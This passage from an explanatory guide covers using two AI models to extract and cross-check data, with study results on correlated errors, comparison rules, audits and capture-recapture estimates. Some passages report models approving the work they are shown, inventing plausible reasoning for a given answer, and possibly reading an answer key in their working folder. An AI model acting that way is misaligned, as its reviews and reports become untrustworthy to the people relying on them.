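| GPT fully correct | 315 | 13 | 328 |
| GPT not fully correct | 11 | 45 | 56 |
| Total | 326 | 58 | 384 |

If the two models' errors had been independent, both would have failed together about eight times, but they did so 45 times. The error correlation is about 0.75, close to the 0.80 that Chen found between repeated answers from a single model. On this job, using a model from another company may have been hardly more useful than running the same model twice.

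Strict grading explains little of this pattern. The resident marked an answer as partially correct if, for example, it gave the right average but left out the range, and two models could easily omit the same detail. But the pattern also appears among the answers graded as incorrect. GPT had 25 of those and Gemini had 21, and both were incorrect on 15 of the same fields. If their errors were independent, the expected overlap would be between one and two fields.

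The table doesn't show how often the two models' wrong answers matched. If none of the 45 pairs matched, a comparison would have flagged them all, and every agreed value would have been right. If they all matched, 45 of the 360 agreed values, or 12.5%, would have been wrong. Vivekanantha and colleagues report 342 agreements, but this figure seems to count matching grades rather than matching answers, because it is almost exactly the number of fields on which both models were graded correct or both partially correct.

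Many of the errors came from assigning a surgical technique to the wrong operation, for instance to the first operation instead of the repeat. The students in Zhu and colleagues' experiment similarly attached numbers to the wrong patient group, and comparing their answers didn't reduce these errors. Of the 45 co-failures, 13 were in a single paper.

The grading is a weak point because the resident wasn't blinded to the models' outputs and had also approved the reference answers. Mistakes in those answers could therefore have inflated the number of co-failures. The test also covered only eight papers on one operation, so the results may not generalize well to other subjects.

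Running both models cost $3.22 in total, and neither took longer than 36 minutes. At that price, the second model costs little compared with reviewers' time.

### Easy and hard questions

Two connected studies show how much the value of agreement between models depends on the question. For *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI*, Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Perplexity's Sonar Pro extract 22 variables from 91 articles about the use of AI on brain scans. *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* (Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues, 2026) then used the same answers to study agreement.

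The first study counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference exactly, after some standard abbreviations were expanded. By this measure, the models were right on 46.5% to 56.4% of items. They all scored 0% on each article's main performance result, although they had found the right result in about 90% of the articles. For the second study, three reviewers also judged the answers by meaning, which raised the models' measured accuracy to between 80.5% and 83.4%.

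The table shows how often the most common answer was right. It leaves out eight items for which all four models answered "not reported".

| How the four models split | Items | Right by exact match | Right by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four agreed | 910 | 85.8% | 95.3% |
| Three agreed | 330 | 52.7% | 72.7% |
| Two agreed, and the others each differed | 321 | 29.6% | 72.0% |
| Two against two | 88 | no single answer | no single answer |
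| All four differed | 345 | no single answer | no single answer |

Unanimous answers were much more reliable than any single model's, but 43 of the 910 were wrong even when judged by meaning. If the models' errors had been independent, all four would have been wrong on only about two of the 1,994 items.

Many of the disagreements were only about wording. On the 1,084 items without unanimous answers, the models' individual answers still had the right meaning about 71% of the time. If every disagreement had been about meaning, that average could have been at most 50%, because different answers to one question can't all be correct. When all four answers differed, at least one was correct 96.2% of the time, so a reviewer would usually have needed only to choose among them.

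Sanlier and colleagues also divided the variables into three levels of difficulty. These results use exact matching:

| Difficulty | Example | All items | Unanimous items | Unanimous answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Year of publication | 637 | 524 | 96.6% |
| Medium | Country the data came from | 728 | 365 | 73.2% |
| High | Number of patients or scans | 637 | 21 | 38.1% |

The models agreed on only 21 of the hard questions and were wrong on 13 of those 21. The resulting 38.1% accuracy is alarming, but it has little practical effect because a rule that accepts only unanimous answers would send nearly all the hard questions to a person.

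The medium level accounts for 98 of the 129 unanimous answers that didn't match the reference. Many of these may differ only in format. For example, the four models agreed very closely on the name of the journal, but each matched the reference in only about a third of the articles. Four models are unlikely to have misread so many journal names in the same way. Sanlier and colleagues don't break down the results by meaning for each level, so the true accuracy at the medium level is unknown.

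The same doubt applies to their argument that the models share errors. They measured agreement with Fleiss's κ, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement was 0.376 among the four models and fell to 0.304 when the reference was added as a fifth rater. Shared errors would cause such a drop, but so would a reference that uses different labels from the models.

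*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) found a larger gap when models chose from a fixed set of labels. Three models classified why students had gone wrong in 100 items from maths tutoring sessions. On similar κ scales, their agreement was 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the labels that human raters had settled on. Their majority vote scored 0.57 against those labels, slightly below the best single model. The two human raters had agreed with each other less than the models did, so the task leaves room for interpretation.

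Disagreement between runs of one model can also help identify less reliable answers. In a second experiment, Romanov and colleagues had seven models determine whether ten papers on lab-grown brain tissue met 23 reporting criteria. Each model answered five times. Unanimous answers matched the human reviewers 93.2% of the time, compared with 65.0% for four-to-one splits and 55.2% for three-to-two splits. Majority voting reached at most 89.2% agreement with the reviewers across five runs of one model, and 93.3% across five different models. These figures cover only the criteria on which the two reviewers agreed (about 79%), which were probably the clearer ones.

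The brain-scan study used only PDFs that contained digital text, and every model received the same converted text. The models ran with their reasoning modes off, and the study didn't test how often they invented values. Any mistake in the text conversion or the prompt would have reached all four models, and the results can't show how many of the 43 wrong unanimous answers came from such mistakes.

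### A rule that moved every model's result

Gun's study of company filings comes closest to separating the models' errors from errors caused by how the task was set up. It kept the models' answers fixed and changed one of the rules for processing them.

Gun wanted to know which American companies' annual reports state a debt covenant with a specific limit. Debt covenants are conditions in loan agreements, such as a requirement that a company's debt stay below four times its earnings. Breaking one can give the lender more control over the company. Gun sampled 15,600 reports from 2000 to 2025, with 200 from each combination of year and size group.

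Four open models from Google, Alibaba and NVIDIA did the extraction through one shared pipeline:

1. Keyword rules selected passages from each report and from any loan documents attached to it. The passages typically covered about 12% of a document's text.
2. Each model read the same passages with the same prompt, one passage at a time. It recorded every covenant limit it found, along with a supporting quotation.
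3. Code discarded records whose quotation it couldn't find in the passage and ignored limits that weren't plain numbers. It also set aside records that the model had labelled as something other than debt.
4. A filing counted as a "yes" if at least one record survived.

Gun then compared two versions of the last step. In one, only records from the main report counted. In the other, records from the attached loan documents counted as well. The figures are weighted to represent all 165,596 filings from which Gun drew the sample:

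| | Main report only | Attached documents included |
|---|---|---|
| Filings with a "yes", by model | 20.0–22.2% | 22.8–24.8% |
| Disagreement, by pair of models | 5.3–6.2% | 5.4–6.2% |
| All four models agree | 89.2% | 88.9% |

When the attached documents were included, every model's share of "yes" answers rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points. Disagreement between pairs of models changed by at most 0.3 points, because the models mostly changed their answers together. In 310 filings, all four switched from "no" to "yes". In one of these, an attached loan agreement limited the company's debt ratio to 4.00 to 1.00, but the main report gave no figure. Without the attached documents, all four models agreed on the wrong answer.

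Two common agreement statistics were no help. Cohen's κ rose for all six pairs of models, suggesting the results had become more reliable, but Gwet's AC1 fell for all six. Both adjust for chance agreement, and the adjustment depends on how common "yes" answers are.

The choice of rule would also change a researcher's conclusions. The share of filings that state a covenant limit rose by about 13 percentage points between 2000–2006 and 2020–2025 when only the main reports were counted, but by less than eight points when the attached documents were included. The models agreed with one another about the trend under either rule, so comparing their answers would not have revealed that counting only the main reports missed many of the early covenants.

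If text extraction dropped the footer of every invoice page, two models would agree on "not found" for any tax amount printed there.

### How four models missed the same covenants

To find out how often the agreed answers were wrong, Gun had two stronger models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, read 420 of the filings. These models read the whole report and all the attached loan documents instead of the selected passages.

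| Answer from the four models | Filings | Read in full | Stated a covenant limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All "yes" | 2,834 | 140 | 138 |
| Mixed | 1,736 | 60 | 48 |
| All "no", loan document attached | 833 | 60 | 11 |
| All "no", no loan document attached | 9,458 | 120 | 5 |
| All "no", no passages selected | 739 | 40 | 0 |

Unanimous "yes" answers were almost always right, but Gun estimates that 5.2% of unanimous "no" answers were wrong (95% confidence interval 2.5% to 9.2%). The interval is wide partly because the largest group contributed only five errors to the estimate. About one in eight filings that state a covenant limit got a "no" from all four models, so no way of combining the four answers could recover them.

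The readers found 16 wrong unanimous "no" answers in this sample, and Gun traced every one to a rule that all four models shared:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| The prompt didn't ask for that kind of clause | 8 |
| The keyword rules hadn't selected the passage | 5 |
| The limit was a formula, and the code counted only plain numbers | 2 |
| The code rejected a correct quotation | 1 |

In the last case, all four models had found the covenant. The sentence ran across a page break, and each model left the page number and header out of its quotation. The code couldn't find the quotations in the text, so it discarded all four records. An overly strict quotation check can delete the same correct answer from every model's output.

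*Double Triangle Annotation* recommends pairing models from different providers so that their failures don't correlate. Gun used models from three developers, but this did not protect against a missing passage or a faulty check. When Gun ran two more models through the same pipeline, all six switched together on 270 of the 310 filings.

In half of the 16 cases, the models followed the prompt, but the prompt was narrower than Gun's own definition of a covenant limit. If only the most ordinary kind of covenant counts, the estimated error rate among unanimous "no" answers falls from about 5% to about 1%. Errors caused by the prompt still put wrong answers in the finished table, and it is easy to write too narrow a prompt in any extraction job.

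A different model can still help when the shared error comes from how the models classify a clause. Gun found this by turning off the rule that set aside records labelled as something other than debt. Disagreement between pairs of models fell by 1.7 to 2.9 percentage points, because the models had often labelled the same clause differently. But in 56 filings, all four models had mislabelled a genuine covenant, usually as a regulatory capital requirement. The prompt may have encouraged this, because its list of regulatory terms included some that loan agreements also use. One of the two extra models, Qwen 3.8 Flash Next, had already counted 41 of these 56 filings correctly, so adding it would have exposed those errors as disagreements.

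The reference may also contain errors, because the two readers are themselves language models and could have overlooked the same covenant. They agreed on 410 of the 420 filings, and Gun settled the other ten by hand. Gun also labelled 40 clauses without seeing the readers' answers. The readers' answer was settled for 30 of these, and Gun agreed with it on 24, disagreed on two and was undecided on four. The study covers only one pipeline and one yes-or-no question, and the four extractors were mid-sized models, so the 5% rate may not apply to other jobs.

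Human double-keying has a similar blind spot when it serves as the reference. *The American Medical Directory Panel* (2026) compared five machine workflows with a double-entered human transcription of two old physician directories of roughly 140,000 and 150,000 entries. For the 1921 edition, the best-performing workflow named in the results recovered 97.45% of the entries that people had typed. The comparison leaves out any entry that both the people and the machine missed.

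### What agreement bought and what it hid

The table compares the four studies. "Review saved" is the share of answers a person wouldn't have to check if agreement between the models were enough to accept an answer.

| Job | What agreement bought | What it hid | Review saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer trials, two models | Error rate of 6% for agreed answers, against 10–11% for one model | About 21 of 391 values | 87% |
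| Knee surgery, two models | Error rate between 0% and 12.5%, against 15% for one model | At most 45 of 384 fields | 82–94% |
| Brain-scan articles, four models | Error rate of 5% by meaning, against 17–20% for one model | 43 of 1,994 items | 46% |
| Debt covenants, four models | 138 of 140 sampled "yes" answers were right | About 5% of "no" answers | 89% |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the studies defined errors differently and the jobs varied in difficulty. Answers that both models agree on are more likely to be right, but they also tend to be the easy ones, so the lower error rates don't mean that the comparison corrected anything. The overall result improves only when someone settles the disagreements.

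If a person settled every disagreement between the models correctly, the share of wrong values in the cancer study would fall from about 10% to about 5%, and the person would have to review 49 values. In the brain-scan study, the share would fall from at least 17% to about 2%, but the person would have to settle more than half of the items. About 11% of the debt filings would need review, and roughly 4% of all the filings would still have a covenant that every model had missed. For the knee surgery papers, the remaining error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 12%, because nobody knows how many of the 45 pairs of wrong answers matched.

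The brain-scan study saved the least review effort, partly because it required four models to agree and partly because it counted differences in wording as disagreements. Sanlier and colleagues also simulated other rules. If a person only glanced at the items on which three of the four models agreed, and a glance took a fifth of the effort of a full review, the saving would rise from 46% to 59%, but the hidden errors among the unanimous answers would remain. If the rule accepted unanimous answers only for the easy variables, the saving would drop to 26%, and 3.4% of the accepted answers would fail to match the reference exactly, compared with 14.2% for all unanimous answers. These savings are based on assumed effort, since the researchers didn't time any reviewers.

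A third model can also settle disagreements between the first two, as in *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on software that analyses students' comments about teaching. Two models assessed each study separately and disagreed on 1,521 of 15,998 entries, or 9.5%. The third model settled disputed entries. It could see both earlier answers but couldn't change anything the first two models had agreed on. A person checked parts of the output, but the review explicitly doesn't treat its two models as two independent human extractors. It reports no error rate for the 14,477 entries on which the models agreed.

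## Setting up a double-keyed run

Two runs that share a faulty file conversion or a badly worded instruction can make the same error, as the four models did with the debt covenants. So much of the work in double-keying comes before either model starts. The invoice job needs two tables whose errors have as few common causes as possible, rules for comparing the tables, and a way to estimate what the comparison misses.

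### What the two runs should not share

| Part of the job | What can go wrong if both runs share it | How to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Both pick the delivery date when an invoice has two dates | Use models from different developers, the second at least as accurate as the first |
| File conversion | The converter turns a 3 into an 8, and both models copy it | Give one run the page image and the other the extracted text |
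| Passage selection | A script keeps only page 1, and the tax is on page 2 | Give at least one run the whole invoice |
| Prompt wording | Both misread the same ambiguous phrase | Write two prompts from one set of field definitions |
| Session and memory | The second run picks up the first one's answers | Start new sessions with saved memory turned off |
| Scratch files | One run reads or overwrites the other's files | Give each run a folder that the other can't open |
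| Order of files in batches | Both copy a date from the same neighbouring invoice | Shuffle the files for one run |

The evidence for using a different model in the second run is mixed. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested how many of 150 planted errors AI reviewers found in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives stronger support for mixing models. When GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 checked other agents' work, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks.

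Converting the files differently for each run takes little work, and it can help even when both runs use the same model. In *ImmigrationReason*, Afsharrad (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 extract data from 12,375 decisions on American immigration appeals, once from the PDFs and once from transcribed text. The two versions differed on at least one key field in 27.5% of the records. Some of these differences are probably random, but Afsharrad did not run the model twice on identical input, which would have helped show how many.

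Both prompts need the same field definitions. If one asks for the invoice date and the other for the delivery date, the runs will disagree even when both are right. But a flawed shared definition can cause the same error in both runs, so it makes sense to test the definitions on about 50 invoices first. Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions*, revised their instructions after a first round of extracting facts from 200 Slovak drink-driving judgments. The share of values that matched the reference answers rose from 51.8% to 69.6% overall, and from 39.9% to 92.3% for the substance the driver had used.

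Disagreements helped Knap and colleagues find unclear instructions. For example, both people and models disagreed about why the police had stopped a driver, because erratic driving could count as suspected intoxication or as a traffic violation. A definition that covers such cases would prevent many disagreements and some shared errors.

Even in separate folders, the two runs need to be checked for access to each other's files. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 ran in Codex, which can read files in its working directory. Song kept no record of which directory that was, so can't rule out that the model had access to the answer key. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), some reviewers had to judge specifications without seeing the source code, and an audit of every batch of their work confirmed that none of them had opened it. For agents, a script can search each run's log for paths in the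 other run's folder.

### Comparing the two tables

The program should match rows by file identifier, not by position, before it compares any values. It then has to put the values into a common form, which is called normalisation. Exact text comparison would flag every pair in this table, although the two values mean the same:

| First run | Second run | Rule that is too loose | Workable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
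| 3 April 2026 | 2026-04-03 | Compare only month and year, which hides a wrong day | Convert both to year-month-day |
| 1,480.00 | 1480 | Delete all punctuation, which makes 1,480.00 and 14,800.0 identical | Convert both to numbers |
| EUR 1,480 | €1,480 | Ignore the currency, which makes €1,480 and $1,480 identical | Compare amount and currency separately |
| Smith Ltd | SMITH LIMITED | Allow one different letter, which merges Smith with Smyth | Ignore case and expand listed abbreviations |

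If the two models write dates in different formats, exact comparison flags all 1,000 dates. Reviewers then have to find the few real differences among hundreds of false alarms, and they may start approving everything. Comparison rules that are too loose do more harm, because nobody sees the errors they hide. For instance, a program that ignores differences of up to 1% accepts 1,480.00 and 1,490.00 as the same amount.

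Some values are ambiguous even after conversion. If both models return "03/04/2026", one may have interpreted the date as 3 April and the other as 4 March. Asking both for the year-month-day format would reveal the difference. The program should also keep the text as printed, in case both models interpret the date incorrectly.

Asking for less detail also raises agreement. Knap and colleagues had models extract the exact place of an offence and the municipality from 200 judgments on driving despite a ban. Agreement between GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-5 mini, measured by Cohen's κ, was 0.40 for the exact place and 0.86 for the municipality. Extracting the municipality is better if the user needs nothing more precise, but the higher agreement on that field doesn't make the exact places more reliable.

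A simple way to test the rules is to record which rule made each pair match and look at 20 pairs per rule. If any of those pairs contains a real difference, that rule is too loose.

### Settling disagreements from the source

The person who settles a disagreement should look at the original invoice, not the converted text, and be able to reject both answers. In Afsharrad's project, a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, received the source text and both answers for the 3,401 records on which the two runs differed. In 10.1% of these records, it gave a value that neither run had produced, which a majority vote could not have done because it only chooses among existing answers.

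Human adjudicators make mistakes too. In the test of *Double Triangle Annotation* on a page of an old French medical directory, one adjudicator accidentally left every field of an entry blank. In another entry, a hyphen in the surname Taibout looked like a faded letter. One model read "Taitbout" and another "Taihout", and the adjudicator chose "Taitbout". The other pair of models had agreed on "Taitbout", so the error passed every later check. A program can detect blank fields, but finding the wrong name would have required a careful second look at the page.

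Showing the two answers in random order, without the models' names, helps keep the adjudicator from favouring one model. The adjudicator should also note the cause of each disagreement. If 40 disagreements come from one supplier's layout, it is better to clarify the instructions and rerun both models on that supplier's invoices than to correct 40 values by hand, because the layout may also have caused errors on which the models agree.

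Two models can agree on a value but take it from different places in the document. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes a tool for selecting studies for systematic reviews. The tool flags studies that two reviewers exclude for different reasons. The invoice program could similarly flag a net amount of 1,480.00 if one model quotes the line "Net amount" and the other quotes "Total due".

### Why the second model shouldn't see the first one's answers

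A second model that is given the first one's table to correct may miss most of the errors. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)*, a model with this task caught only 2 of 39 deliberate errors and missed every swapped row and column, although it was instructed to compare the table carefully with the sources. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is from 2024 and received the documents five at a time, which may have made the task harder.

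Detection rates were higher in later tests, but reviewers still missed many errors. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older open models found 12.1% of 145 errors under an ordinary prompt and 22.2% when told to verify the content. In Song's experiment, a single review by GPT-5.4 found about 40% of the planted errors. Song's reviewers had no original to compare the text with, so a model that checks a table against invoices should do better.

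Models tend to approve the work they are shown. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) found that models judging agents' work on websites and computers recognised as few as half of the failures, even when a different model had done the work. When the judge had to describe a good result before seeing the work, the share of failures it detected rose by up to 25 percentage points. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) also reports that models given an answer often construct plausible reasoning to support it.

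In a blind run, a model extracts the data without seeing the earlier table, so it can't defer to it, and a program then finds the differences. These experiments don't compare blind runs with reviews on the same files, so they can't show how much better a blind run would be. But a blind run takes little more work than a review, because the model has to read every invoice either way.

### Errors on which both runs agree

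To estimate how many errors the comparison has missed, someone has to check a random sample of the agreed values against the original invoices. If 300 agreed values contain no errors, the 3/n rule from the leakage test puts the true rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. At a rate of 1%, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%. One error in the sample raises the limit to 1.6%, and three raise it to 2.6%.

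In the earlier example with an error correlation of 0.4, the two models agreed on 5,658 values, of which 129 were wrong. A sample of 300 of these values would contain about seven errors on average, and only about one sample in a thousand would contain none. Even if a sample contained no errors, up to 56 of the 5,658 values could still be wrong.

*Double Triangle Annotation* reports no errors in 60 agreed fields, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to 4.9%. The paper calculates a rate of at most 0.4% by assuming that errors are independent, and 60 fields are too few to tell whether they are.

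The sample should include only one value per invoice, because a bad scan can spoil all six of its values. "Not found" answers need their own sample, since they may be wrong far more often than amounts. The auditor also has to work from the complete invoice. Gun had a stronger model recheck some of the debt documents, but it used the same selected passages as the original models, so the check could not reveal any covenant that the selection rules had left out.

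### Items that both runs missed

Auditing the values that both models agree on doesn't reveal items that both missed, such as penalty clauses in a folder of contracts. Capture-recapture, a method from wildlife research, estimates how many items both missed from the overlap between their two lists. Software engineers have used it since 1992 to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, according to Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*.

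Suppose one run finds 180 penalty clauses and the other 170, with 160 in common:

1. Together, the runs found 180 + 170 − 160 = 190 clauses.
2. The second run found 160 of the first run's 180 clauses, or 88.9%.
3. If the runs are independent, the second run also found 88.9% of all the clauses.
4. Its 170 clauses are therefore 88.9% of the total, so the total is 170 / 0.889, or about 191.

The estimated total is n₁n₂/m, where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of items on both. Here it implies that only about one clause is missing from both lists.

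The estimate is too low if the runs tend to miss the same clauses. Suppose there are really 200 clauses. The first run then missed 10% of them, the second missed 15%, and both missed the same 5%, which gives an error correlation of about 0.33. That is an ordinary value for two language models, but it means that ten clauses are missing from both lists rather than one, and the lists are the same in either case.

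Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on incomplete logs of AI agents' actions, excluding 23 runs because of faulty records. In the remaining 277 runs, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions only 10 times with two similar kinds of log, but 269 times when Theodoro added a record of what the agents had changed by the end. In a simulation where the logs lost some types of action more often than others, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time but was hardly any wider, so nothing in the result showed that it was wrong.

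This suggests making the second list by a different method, for example having a person read 30 of the contracts in full. If the person finds 40 penalty clauses and the models found 34 of those, the models' combined recall is about 85%. A third list also helps, because the dependence between two lists can't be measured from those two alone. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three lists for this reason.

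False items push the estimate in the other direction, because an invented clause lengthens one list but normally has no match on the other. The estimate also rises when the program fails to recognise that two entries describe the same clause. If it missed 8 of the 160 matches, the estimate would rise from 191 to 201. Takamatsu and colleagues measured the effect of false items by counting how often parts of a very long computer-checked proof used one another. About 18% of the uses found by a simple text search were false, and the estimate was 1.22 times the true number.

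Errors in matching clauses can cancel out the effect of both models missing the same ones, so the estimated total can look plausible and still be wrong. If the program has matched the clauses correctly, an estimate well above the number found is a good reason to search again. An estimate close to the number found is weak evidence that the list is complete.

### When another method is better

The figures below extend the earlier invoice example. They assume that wrong answers always match and that people settle every disagreement correctly. The audit of 300 values would be extra.

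| Method | Model runs | Values a person looks up | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models, each 5% wrong, r = 0.4 | 2 | 342 | 129 |
| One model run twice, 5% wrong | 2 | about 120 | 241 |
| One stronger model, 2% wrong | 1 | 0 | 120 |
| One model, 5% wrong, then a person checks everything | 1 | 6,000 | depends on the person |

At 20 seconds per value, 342 look-ups take about two hours and 6,000 take 33 hours.

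One stronger model leaves slightly fewer errors here than two weaker ones, and nobody has to settle disagreements. The user doesn't learn which values are wrong, but can estimate roughly how many are by auditing 300 of them. A single model is the best choice when a small, known error rate is acceptable, as in a report on total spending by supplier. It also suits long free-text answers, because two models will rarely word them the same way.

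Running the same model twice is the weakest protection against errors that the model makes every time. Knap and colleagues found that two runs of GPT-5.6-terra agreed with each other on the status of a driver's licence with a κ of 0.90, but the model agreed with the reference answers with a κ of only 0.51. A second run is more useful for finding fields where the model guesses. Jensen, Danielsen and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, ran GPT-4o twice on 11 papers, using separate accounts and a new chat for each paper. Their grades for the two runs' answers matched 98.2% of the time when the paper reported the information and 77.2% when it did not. Running one model twice therefore makes sense in a pilot, or when confidentiality rules allow only one model.

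For the last method in the table, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, report a trial within six systematic reviews. Versions of Claude extracted data from medical studies, and a person verified the results. Other reviewers did the same work without AI. Adjudicators who did not know which method had produced an answer compared 9,341 values from 63 studies:

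| | Claude, then a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Using Claude saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Missing data was the most common error with both methods, so the human check did not solve the problem of omissions. The newest model in the trial was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Current models should produce better first drafts, but people may not check them as carefully.

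The trial also shows why a comparison has to allow for differences in wording. The two methods gave different answers for 22.8% of the values, but their error rates add up to only 20.0%, so for at least 2.8% of the values the answers differed and both counted as correct.

Having a person check all of a model's work suits a few dozen documents that require expert judgement, such as the medical studies in a systematic review, but it becomes too slow with thousands of files. The checker may stay more independent if the model's conclusion is hidden at first. By default, the tool described in *TiAb Review Plugin* highlights relevant passages for the human reviewer but hides the model's decision.

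Double-keying with two different models is the better choice for large jobs with short, well-defined answers, when one error can be expensive and no single model is accurate enough. Paying 1,000 invoices is such a job. A company could save work by double-keying only the supplier, invoice number and total, and relying on one model and an audit for the other three fields.
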